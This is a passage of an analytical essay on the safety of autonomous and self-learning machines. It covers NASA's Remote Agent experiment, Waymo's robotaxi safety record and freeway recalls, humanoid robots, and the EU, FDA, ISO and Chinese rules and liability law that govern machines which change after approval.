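NASA faced most of these questions in May 1999, when it let a program called Remote Agent control the space probe Deep Space 1. The program planned the probe's activities, carried them out and diagnosed faults, using a model of the probe that engineers had written. NASA JPL later reported that the agency's scientists regarded it as a precursor of "self-aware, self-controlled and self-operated robots". Remote Agent fits the functional definition, since it used a self-model to choose its actions. But it could not learn, as the trade journalist John McHale noted, so it could not update its model of the probe.

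The diagnosis worked by elimination. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) explains that the model described each component as being in one of several modes, such as open, closed or stuck closed for a valve. The software tracked every command and checked which combinations of modes fit the sensor readings. If it had told a thruster valve to open and the probe didn't turn, "open" no longer fit but "stuck closed" did. The software could then look for another way to turn the probe, even though no sensor measured the valve directly.

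Remote Agent could also work at different levels of autonomy. Ground controllers could give it an ordinary list of commands, send it a plan prepared on Earth, or give it goals and let it do the planning. The team planned to use these levels as steps, first building confidence with a 12-hour run that used a plan made on the ground and no engine thrust, then moving to a six-day run with onboard planning.

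In *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, Nayak, Bernard and colleagues describe how they tested the software first. The most realistic test equipment was scarce and ran no faster than real time, so on one such system they could complete only ten tests in four weeks. They therefore did most of their testing on simple simulators, some of which ran seven times faster than real time. On these, they varied the planner's goals and starting conditions in about 200 ways and simulated hundreds of likely faults. These tests found more than 800 bugs in six months. The team then ran six of the most likely and most serious fault scenarios on a better simulator and found no new bugs. They used the most realistic equipment mainly to test normal operation and check the probe's safety.

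The tests wrongly assumed that turning the probe took at most 20 minutes, when it could take over an hour. In early 1999 the team found that cases like this sometimes made the planner run out of time. It was too late to redo everything, so they worked out the 25 moments at which the structure of a plan would change and tested 88 starting times around them. The planner still failed at about 0.5% of possible starting times, and the team prepared a procedure in case that happened in flight.

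They also became reluctant to fix bugs. From January 1999, a board of senior members had to approve every change to the code, down to individual lines. It rejected 18 of 66 requests, including six of the last ten. Each fix would have changed software that had already been through several rounds of tests, and there was no time to repeat them. The board often preferred to keep a known bug and plan the flight so that it wouldn't matter. This is very different from letting a robot rewrite its own policy every night.

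The main protection was simple. One command, from the ground or from the probe's own fault-protection software, would shut Remote Agent down completely.

An unrelated fault on 6 May then took about a week to fix, and the project needed its engineers for an asteroid flyby in July. That left one week for the experiment instead of three, and the project skipped the 12-hour run. Nayak and colleagues present this as a sign of confidence in the software. It was, but the project also dropped a check the software was meant to pass before going further because time was short.

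The two-day run, a compressed version of the six-day one, began on 17 May. Remote Agent planned its work, photographed asteroids for navigation, handled a simulated fault in a camera switch by making a new plan, and started the engine. About 20 hours in, controllers noticed that it hadn't switched the engine off on time. The probe was healthy and in no apparent danger. The controllers used low-level commands to investigate, then stopped the experiment with about 70% of its objectives complete.

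By late that afternoon they had found the cause. Two parts of the program ran at the same time, and one stretch of code lacked a safeguard to keep them from interfering with each other. If the wrong part got there first, each would wait forever for a signal from the other, which programmers call a deadlock. The two parts had raced through that code thousands of times on the ground without a deadlock. By the rule of three, 3,000 races without a deadlock would only show that it happens less than once in 1,000 races.

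The team wrote a patch, designed a new six-hour run to cover the remaining objectives, and tested both overnight. The project accepted the new run but refused the patch, because ten hours of testing was not enough. Controllers would fly with a bug they understood, which was unlikely to recur in six hours, and they had a procedure ready if it did.

The deadlock didn't recur, but supporting software failed to confirm that the engine had changed state, so Remote Agent stopped the start-up. From then on, Remote Agent's model of the probe no longer matched its actual state. The mismatch was harmless, and Remote Agent completed the rest of its objectives.

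Nayak and colleagues report that the experiment met 100% of its objectives, but that figure counts abilities the software demonstrated at least once, such as replanning after a failure. Its record would look much worse if judged on reliability, since it had two unexpected faults in two short runs. Neither fault did any damage, because controllers stopped the software after the deadlock, the later mismatch happened to be harmless, and the probe was in open space with nothing to hit. Such faults would be much more likely to do harm in a robot working among people. McHale reported that NASA's managers still weren't ready to give software complete control of an expensive spacecraft.

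### Waymo on city streets

Waymo has widened autonomy further than any humanoid maker. It starts in a new place with closed-course trials, then tests in phases on public roads (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It now operates in 15 US metropolitan areas. It has also added cars quickly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 vehicles with older software, and the company's recalls of November 2026 cover 4,488.

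Waymo's safety record on ordinary streets is very good. The company reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. That implies about three such crashes instead of 58. It also reports 82% fewer crashes causing any injury and 93% fewer pedestrian crashes with injuries.

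Waymo compiles these figures itself, but it takes them from crash reports it must send to the regulator, and it publishes enough detail for other researchers to repeat the analysis. It also adjusts the comparison for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The comparison is still limited, and Quartz reports the objection that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance.

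Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in three individual cities because it had none there. These results are a good case for applying the rule of three, which estimates an upper limit for the rate of an event that has not yet been observed.

| City | Driverless miles | Serious crashes expected from average drivers | Upper bound on Waymo's rate, per million miles | Average drivers' rate, per million miles |
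|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The clean record in Los Angeles is strong evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers, and the one in Austin is only just strong enough to count as such. The record in Atlanta is weak evidence, because average human drivers would have about a 15% chance of going that far without a serious crash. Waymo's good record elsewhere makes it likely that the cars are safer in Atlanta too, but only if Atlanta resembles the other cities in the ways that affect crash risk.

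### Waymo on freeways

The comparison with human drivers covers surface streets and leaves out freeways. It was on freeways that widening the operating domain went badly.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six incidents in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes |
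| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco | Waymo restricted freeway driving again, to find the causes |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installed new software | Freeway driving resumed from 25 June |
| 1 October to 9 November | Eleven more closed-lane incidents | California barred the cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere |

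In the spring events, Waymo's cars either failed to recognise the construction zones or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, according to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Rivers (2026) gives the autumn figures in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, and notes that none of those incidents caused a collision or injury. On 6 November, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, a car also tried to pass police who were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it.

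Seven cars made the same mistake on one day because they all ran the same software, so the episodes don't look like the "largely isolated incidents" Waymo called them. Treating the cars as seven independent drivers who each slipped up would be misleading, because a fault in shared software is present in every car as soon as the company installs it.

Returning to tighter limits worked well. Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving within a day of the May incidents. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater but only slowed down, and drove into it. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo used weather controls and map changes the same day to keep its cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood, although it hadn't yet developed a permanent fix.

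Waymo's problems recurred when it resumed freeway driving. It did so twice, in spring and in June, and both times its cars went on to enter more closed lanes. In June it resumed nine days after it began to install the new software. There were eleven incidents in the 40 days to 9 November, or about one every 3.6 days. To show with 95% confidence that a new fix had cut this rate to a tenth, Waymo would need about 109 days without an incident, with the same amount of freeway driving per day, and longer if incidents keep happening in clusters. Simulation and closed courses can shorten that time because testers can set up as many construction zones as they like, though only of the kinds they think of.

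Waymo has returned to supervised driving on freeways, with trained specialists behind the wheel. Potter reports that California wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. According to Rivers, Waymo still had no final remedy for the problem with closed lanes at the end of November. It had already fixed a separate fault, covered by a second recall, in which cars failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

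As part of the June remedy, Waymo gave its remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered a construction zone. This is useful once somebody knows the car is there, but a car that hasn't recognised the zone has nothing to trigger a call for help. And as in the Cruise collision, remote staff can't prevent what happens before they respond.

Remote backup also depends on the cars not all needing help at once. Suppose 1,000 cars each need one minute of help every ten hours. Two people could handle the average load. But if a blackout turns off every traffic light in the city and all 1,000 cars call within five minutes, the company needs 200 people. A blackout in San Francisco did force Waymo to take cars off the road, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. A gate for remote backup should therefore test the worst hour as well as the average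 one.

### Humanoids at work and at home

Humanoids are at a much earlier stage. Until recently, makers mostly kept them behind barriers. Even if Agility Robotics' machines had no harmful failures in their 65,000 hours at customers' sites, the rule of three would only put the failure rate below about one per 22,000 hours, with 95% confidence. That limit would apply only to robots working out of people's reach.

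Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expected the barriers to be removed within 18 months, and noted that Agility, Boston Dynamics and 1X already had large advance orders while safety standards weren't ready. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and also found that standards lagged behind the technology. Most of the studies covered physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and coping with falls, and fewer covered software security or standards.

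Koetsier quotes Erikk Cass of iMerit on why homes are harder for robots than factories: they have children, pets, clutter, changing light and half-hidden objects. Cass thinks humanoids are about a decade behind driverless cars in their systems for learning from every failure. His company sells data services to robot makers, so he has an interest in that conclusion, but Waymo's year suggests that even the most experienced company finds it hard to turn failures into lasting fixes.

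Some makers use teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from elsewhere, for tasks the robot can't yet do alone. When 1X began taking orders for its $20,000 home humanoid, NEO, in October 2025, it said that its staff could steer the robot through chores it hadn't learned, with the owner's agreement. This is a sensible way to start, and it produces training data, but it lets a stranger see inside someone's home and makes deployment figures hard to interpret. If a person steers the robot for 900 of its first 1,000 hours, only the other 100 are evidence about its autonomy, while the 900 are evidence about the hardware and the operator. A maker that uses operating hours to justify giving a robot more autonomy should therefore publish teleoperated and autonomous hours separately.

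The best-known complaint about humanoid safety came from Robert Gruendel, who had been in charge of product safety at the American maker Figure and sued the company in November 2025. He alleged that Figure had dismissed him after he warned that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that a malfunctioning robot had cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure denied the allegations and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. The lawsuit does not show how often robots injure people. It is relevant because a gate between stages of autonomy depends on someone who can refuse to let a robot advance, and an employee who can lose their job for refusing is in a weak position to do so.

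A short list of injuries does not show that humanoids are safe, because few people have been within reach of one while it worked by itself. Companies that run driverless cars have to report even minor crashes to a federal regulator, which is why Waymo's failures are so well documented. If a humanoid knocked over a toddler in a private kitchen, the incident might never appear in a public record unless the family complained or the maker published it.

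### The case against going slowly

People are also hurt when deployment is delayed, though they are harder to identify. Waymo estimated that its cars, then driving over four million miles a week, prevented about one serious-injury crash every eight days. If that's right, taking the whole fleet off the road for a year would lead to about 46 more such crashes. Anyone who asks for another year of tests should have to explain why the tests would justify those crashes.

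This is a strong argument for Waymo's service on city streets. It's weaker for freeways, because the estimate doesn't come from freeway driving and the street service continues during the pause. Expanding in steps reduces what is lost by being cautious, because the company could withdraw from the roads where its cars had a known problem and keep the benefit everywhere else.

The argument's main premise does not hold for humanoids. Robotaxis replace human drivers, who injure people often enough for a safer machine to make a measurable difference, whereas a humanoid that moves boxes replaces a worker who seldom injures anyone else. The humanoid might spare that worker a back injury, and a home robot might let a disabled person live alone, so delay does some harm. But nobody can yet quantify that harm with figures like Waymo's, and a humanoid's first few thousand hours near people are the least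 well understood.

Another objection is that caution prevents people from learning, because a robot behind a barrier never meets the situations that would show whether it's safe without one. That's true, and it's a reason to let the robot act among people with a human supervisor close by before it acts unsupervised.

The objection about competition is harder to answer. A company that waits 18 months for its 300,000 hours may lose its customers to one that doesn't, and the public then gets the less careful company's robots. Governments can have the same worry about other countries. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes how China is pushing ahead. In June 2026 its industry ministry and state assets regulator started a programme that aims for regular use of humanoids in representative settings by the end of the year, and for the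 capacity to deploy them on the scale of 10,000 units. In August the ministry published a draft plan for at least 100 standards by 2028, including methods for testing and grading robots' abilities.

So the machines would arrive up to two years before some of the standards for judging them. This order has some justification, because it is hard to write good tests for work that no robot has done. Xinhua mentions reflections and dust that disrupt a robot's perception, and factories discover problems like these by using robots. But the number of machines changes the risk more than anything else on the list.

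In one respect a large fleet helps. Ten thousand robots working eight hours a day would complete 300,000 hours in less than four days, instead of 18 months. The trouble is what happens if the answer is bad. Suppose an update introduces a fault that injures somebody once every 100,000 hours, and the maker takes eight weeks to find and remove it, as Waymo did with the school buses. With robots working 40 hours a week, the expected number of injuries is

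100 robots: 100 × 40 × 8 / 100,000 = 0.32

10,000 robots: 10,000 × 40 × 8 / 100,000 = 32

The fault and the engineers are the same in both cases. A maker under pressure to grow can reduce the harm by giving each update to 100 robots first. At that rate of injury, though, those robots would most likely finish their eight weeks without hurting anyone, and the update would go out to the other 9,900. To catch a fault that rare, the maker has to look for near misses among the first 100 robots, or stop the larger group in much less than eight weeks.

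## What do laws and standards require of machines that change themselves?

A maker that tries an update on 100 robots before sending it to the rest is usually following its own policy. Laws and standards limit that choice. They differ mainly in whether a machine may change after approval and who must check the change. The European Union's new machinery law will apply from 20 January 2027, and China's first national standards for humanoids will take effect on 1 April. In the United States, makers of medical software can already ask the regulator to approve changes in advance.

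### What the European Union lets a machine learn

The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive that still governs machines sold in December 2026. The regulation does not cover cars, military and police machines, or machines built for temporary research use in laboratories, so it probably would not cover the Columbia arm, but it would cover a warehouse humanoid.

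The regulation covers machines that learn after sale, which it calls "self-evolving behaviour", but it doesn't define the term, as the testing company Intertek (2025) points out. An arm that relearns its body every night clearly fits. A robot whose neural network stopped learning before delivery is harder to classify. The preamble exempts software that can't learn and is programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. The robot's network can no longer learn, but nobody programmed its behaviour in the ordinary sense.

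Before selling a learning machine, the manufacturer must assess the foreseeable risks of how its behaviour is meant to evolve. Changes that the manufacturer foresaw or planned don't require a new assessment, but a "substantial modification" does. That means a physical or digital change that the manufacturer didn't foresee, that makes the machine more dangerous, and that calls for certain kinds of new protective measures.

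Suppose a hospital fits its delivery robot with a heavy tool that the manufacturer never planned for, and the robot needs a wider base to stay upright. The hospital has to reassess the robot and takes on the manufacturer's duties. Now suppose the robot learns by itself to carry loads at arm's length, which nobody foresaw, and needs the same wider base. No person made that modification, and the regulation doesn't name anyone to reassess the robot. The duty would probably fall on the manufacturer, which also has to prevent dangerous learning.

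That second duty is the strictest part of the law. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions, and neither the robot nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. A self-evolving machine must also stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. For example, a humanoid may learn a better grip, but it may not reduce the approved separation distance from people.

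A learned self-model can cause a robot to breach such a limit without changing the limit. Suppose the rule keeps the robot's hand 5 centimetres from a wall, and a new self-model represents the hand as 2 centimetres shorter than it is. The real gap can then shrink to 3 centimetres. On a narrow reading, the robot has changed no safety setting, but another clause forbids parameters to change "in an uncontrolled way" where that could be dangerous, and it probably covers this case.

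### When an outsider has to check

Manufacturers assess most machines themselves, but the Machinery Regulation requires an outside assessment of systems that use machine learning, have fully or partly self-evolving behaviour, and perform a safety function. If such a system is built into a machine, the outside assessment covers only that system.

Two robot arms with the same learned self-model can face different assessment requirements. The first uses the model to plan its movements, while a laser scanner with fixed software stops the arm when somebody comes near. The second uses the model in the monitor that decides when to stop. Only the second arm's learning system performs a safety function, so only that system needs an outside assessment on this ground. This gives makers a reason to keep learned parts out of the safety layer, which is good engineering anyway. But the first arm's planner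 can change every night, and only the maker has to assess the risks.

Industry associations asked that the outside assessments not become compulsory until at least 24 months after the European Commission finishes its guidance on them. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed the delay. As of August 2026, the date had not changed, and EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) still gave 20 January 2027 as the start of the whole regulation.

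### Remote supervisors and records

Autonomous mobile machines must also stay inside a protected zone, carry devices that detect people and obstacles, or do both, depending on the risk assessment. Where remote supervision is relevant, the supervisor must receive alerts about dangerous situations but doesn't have to watch constantly. The machine must not run while the supervisory function is off.

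The supervisor can only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position, and must be able to see it and its surroundings, directly or indirectly, to do so. The machine must carry out its safety functions itself even when it is following remote orders, which seems a sensible lesson to draw from cases like the Cruise collision. A home robot whose maker steers it through chores from elsewhere presumably needs more than a supervisory function, because steering goes well beyond those three actions.

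The rules on stopping allow for humanoids that would fall over without power. An emergency stop must not create additional risks, and a machine doesn't need one if having it wouldn't reduce the risk. For ordinary pauses, the motors may stay powered as long as the control system monitors the stop.

The robot also has to keep records:

| Record | How long the data must last |
|---|---|
| Which software the machine needs to operate safely | Available at all times |
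| Evidence of any change to installed software or its configuration | No period given |
| Interventions, and versions of safety software uploaded after sale | Five years after the upload |
| Data on safety-related decisions by software | One year after collection |

Interempresas' *Reglamento de Máquinas y Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia, leídos desde la planta* emphasises that evidence of changes must cover authorised changes too. This matters for a robot that updates itself, because the five-year rule refers to uploaded versions, and a self-model that the robot fits overnight is not uploaded. If the rule did cover such self-models, a robot that fitted a new one every night would have to log about 1,800 versions in five years. The log would need to record how much each version differs from the approved one, or an inspector would have little hope of finding the night when something went wrong.

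### What the 2026 amendments changed

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for high-risk AI, and a machine with a learned safety system would have had to comply with both that Act and the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, largely removed that overlap when it came into force on 27 July 2026. Only a few provisions of the AI Act now apply directly to machinery. To replace the rest, the Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

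For up to 18 months, learning machines may have to meet the Machinery Regulation without the extra AI requirements. Little is lost compared with the alternative, because the Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's own rules for AI in products to the same day. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from KAN, a German body that works on occupational safety standards, describes the machinery amendment as a late proposal that was contentious for a long time. EUROGIP expects the amendment's effect to depend on what the Commission writes.

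The move may drop a useful AI Act rule that lets the provider of a system that keeps learning list its planned changes at the first assessment, so that they don't count as substantial modifications. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the list of AI Act provisions that the Commission has to carry over, and the article containing this rule isn't on it. The Machinery Regulation has a roughly equivalent exemption for changes that the manufacturer foresaw or planned, but it leaves open how specific the plan has to be. A manufacturer could write that its robot "will adapt to its surroundings", which covers almost everything and gives an assessor nothing to test.

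The Omnibus also tightened the AI Act's definition of a safety component. AI used only for things like convenience or performance optimisation doesn't count unless its failure would endanger people. A maker therefore can't exempt a self-model just by saying it improves accuracy. But AI in a product is high-risk under the Act only if the product also needs an outside safety assessment, so the extra requirements probably wouldn't apply to the planner in the first arm anyway.

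### Approving changes before they happen

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks for a much more detailed plan. A maker normally has to submit a new application before significantly changing an authorised medical device, which is awkward for software that could improve every few months. Congress authorised "predetermined change control plans" in December 2022, and the FDA published its final guidance on plans for AI-enabled software in December 2024. The maker submits the plan with its application for the device. If the agency accepts the plan, the maker can make the planned changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

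The FDA designed the plan's three parts for medical software, but a maker could also fill them in for a robot arm that relearns its model of its own body. The figures in the right-hand column are illustrative.

| Part of the plan | What the FDA expects | A version for the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each specific change, whether it happens automatically, and whether it is the same on every device | Each arm may adjust its link lengths by up to 5 mm and joint offsets by up to 1° from the approved values, but may not change its speed limits |
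| Modification protocol | How the maker will collect data, retrain, test against fixed criteria and install the update | The arm touches ten surveyed points and passes if every error is below 3 mm; if it fails, it stops and calls a technician |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined, and how the protocol controls the risks | Better accuracy, weighed against the risk that a knocked measuring post makes a bad model pass |

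The idea suits recalibration well because lengths and angles have clear numerical limits and can be checked against a surveyed post. Measuring every change from the approved version also guards against slow drift.

It works less well for recovery from damage. A badly bent link would soon exceed the 5-millimetre limit, so the arm would stop when self-reliance would be most useful. The maker could add particular kinds of damage to the plan, much as the team behind the soft wrist prepared 30 reference models, but would have to show that the arm stays safe with each. An open-ended plan to "learn new tasks" would be even harder, because nobody can write the tests before knowing the tasks.

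Approving a plan for changes is also different from approving each change. With ordinary software, the maker can test one update and then send it to every device. If each of 100 robot arms relearned a model of its own body every night, the fleet would produce 100 different updates a night, and each arm would have to test its own. Suppose one update in 100 is bad and the test misses 5% of the bad ones. Each arm then has a 0.05% chance of installing a bad update each night, or about 17% over a year. Across the fleet, about 18 bad updates would be installed a year. The regulator would therefore need to examine the test's error rate and what happens after a bad update is installed, as well as the limits on learning.

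These plans apply only to medical devices. A surgical or rehabilitation robot could use one, but there is no equivalent approval process for a warehouse robot. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, has no standard specifically for robots and relies mostly on employers' general duties and industry standards.

### Standards for industrial and walking robots

The main industry standard is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025. Its first part covers the robot, and its second covers the robot in a particular application, including the tool, the workpiece and the surrounding layout. The company that assembles the application has to assess all of it. This works well for an arm that changes only when somebody reprograms it or replaces its gripper. But an arm that corrects its self-model overnight has the same tool and layout in the morning, so nothing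 visible prompts a new assessment.

ISO 10218 fits legged robots badly because it was developed around machines that don't fall over when they lose power. ISO has been working on a separate safety standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced. In September, Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) summarised a guide that covered five ISO texts on the safety of humanoid and legged robots, probably including ISO 25785-1. ISO had published none of the five when the guide was written.

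ISO published a standard for legged robots around the same time, but it deals with performance. CCTV's *中国牵头制定！全球首个腿式机器人国际标准发布* (2026) describes tests of how well a robot copes with stairs, slopes and obstacles, perceives its surroundings and makes decisions. A robot could do well on these tests and still be unsafe, for example by falling on someone when its battery fails.

The lack of safety standards also matters legally. In the EU, regulators presume that a machine meets the legal requirements if it complies with a harmonised standard, which is a European standard the EU has listed for that purpose. Following one is voluntary, but without one the maker has to show by its own reasoning that the robot is safe. EUROGIP reports that the Machinery Regulation has no harmonised standards on AI yet. Until it does, makers may rely on those listed under the AI Act.

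### China's first humanoid standards

China has moved faster. Its market regulator approved six national standards for humanoids in 2026. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) lists their subjects as general rules, perception, planning, motion control, task operation and simulation testing. E Lei, who is in charge of standards at the Beijing centre that led the drafting on motion control, explained some of the figures in *Beijing Daily*'s *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026):

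| Ability | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Speed near people | At most 0.5 m/s, recommended |
| Walking speed on flat ground, unloaded | Able to reach at least 1 m/s |
| Updates on the state of the body | At least 200 a second |
| Calculating whole-body movement | At most 20 milliseconds per cycle |
| Picking up rigid objects with one arm | At least 90% success |
| Picking up soft or fragile objects with one arm | At least 85% success |

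*Beijing Daily* calls 0.5 m/s both a "red line" and a recommended maximum, and Gasgoo lists the perception standard as recommended. Both therefore look more like targets than legal limits until a law or a customer's contract makes them binding.

The speed limit would make collisions much less harmful. A 60-kilogram robot has 7.5 joules of kinetic energy at 0.5 m/s, compared with 30 at 1 m/s. But the limit would do little about falls. If the same robot topples and its centre of mass drops half a metre, it releases about 290 joules, however slowly it was walking.

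The requirement of 200 updates a second keeps the robot's information about itself fresh, but doesn't ensure that its self-model is accurate. E compares the updates to the robot looking at itself 200 times a second, and thinks that a humanoid with a lower rate could barely move. At 0.5 m/s, the robot moves only 2.5 millimetres between updates. But a slipped shoulder sensor would give the wrong angle at every update, and the standard would need a separate test of accuracy to catch the error.

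E describes the figures as an industry minimum that leaves makers free to choose their technology. The simulation standard gives every maker the same virtual tests. This could help with robots that learn, because repeating a simulated test after each update is much cheaper than repeating a physical one. Neither *Beijing Daily* nor Gasgoo mentions a requirement to repeat the tests after updates.

The larger programme that China's industry ministry proposed in August is still a draft, and the public could comment on it until 23 September. Xinhua reports that it includes a common method for grading robots' abilities, assessments of their social impact, and a unique identifier for each humanoid. An identifier would help investigators trace a robot after an accident. If robots learn separately, investigators would also need to know which version of the software and self-model the robot was using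 when the accident happened.

### Do the rules assume that robots stay the same?

Critics can fairly complain that safety standards assume fixed behaviour, but this is truer of the technical standards than of the laws.

| Rules | May the machine change after approval? | Who checks the change? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation, from January 2027 | Yes, within limits that the maker sets before sale | The maker, in advance; also an outside body if the learning system performs a safety function |
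| FDA change control plans, in use | Yes, if the change is in the plan | The FDA checks the plan and the maker checks each change |
| ISO 10218, published in 2025 | Yes, but the change may call for a new risk assessment | Whoever installs or modifies the application |
| ISO 25785-1, in preparation | Not settled | Not settled |
| China's six standards, from April 2027 | No rule in the published accounts | Nobody in particular, though makers can repeat the tests |

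The EU and FDA rules already allow machines to change, but only in ways somebody has foreseen. That condition is reasonable for a robot that recalibrates its arm, but harder to meet for one meant to cope with what nobody foresaw. The maker of such a robot can still specify in advance the results that must never change, such as its stopping distance. The EU's rules come close to this approach, provided that whatever enforces the limits doesn't depend on what the robot has learned.

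### Who pays when a self-made change hurts somebody

The law is clearest in the EU, where a new Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Earlier products remain under the 1985 directive. The new directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects even if they weren't careless. When courts decide whether a product was defective, they must consider its ability to learn after sale. According to the preamble, a manufacturer also remains liable for harm if it designed a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. So a manufacturer can't avoid liability just by showing that the robot made the harmful change itself.

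Anyone else who substantially modifies the robot outside the maker's control becomes liable as its manufacturer. Courts also presume that a product is defective if it violates a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A robot whose learning took it beyond the Machinery Regulation's limits could well trigger this presumption.

Liability is less clear if an owner teaches a home robot a shortcut that later injures a visitor. A court would have to decide whether this was the learning the maker intended, misuse by the owner, or a modification. In many EU countries, makers can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available. That argument is weaker if the maker kept control of the robot through updates, because knowledge gained during that time counts too. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises makers to take account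 of the current state of science and technology in their risk assessments while harmonised standards are missing. The directive doesn't cover damage to property used only for business, so a factory whose robot wrecks another machine has to rely on its contract or on national law.

In the United States, liability depends mostly on state law. FDA approval of the riskiest medical devices can block many state-law claims, but it is unclear whether this protection would cover changes a device makes to itself under an approved plan.

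An injured person may also struggle to prove what the robot had learned. Under the EU directive, they usually have three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, but the Machinery Regulation requires robots to keep data on safety decisions for only one year. If somebody sues after 18 months, the maker may already have lawfully deleted the data. A court can order the maker to disclose the evidence it has, and can presume a defect if the maker refuses, but it can't recover an earlier self-model that the robot has overwritten.
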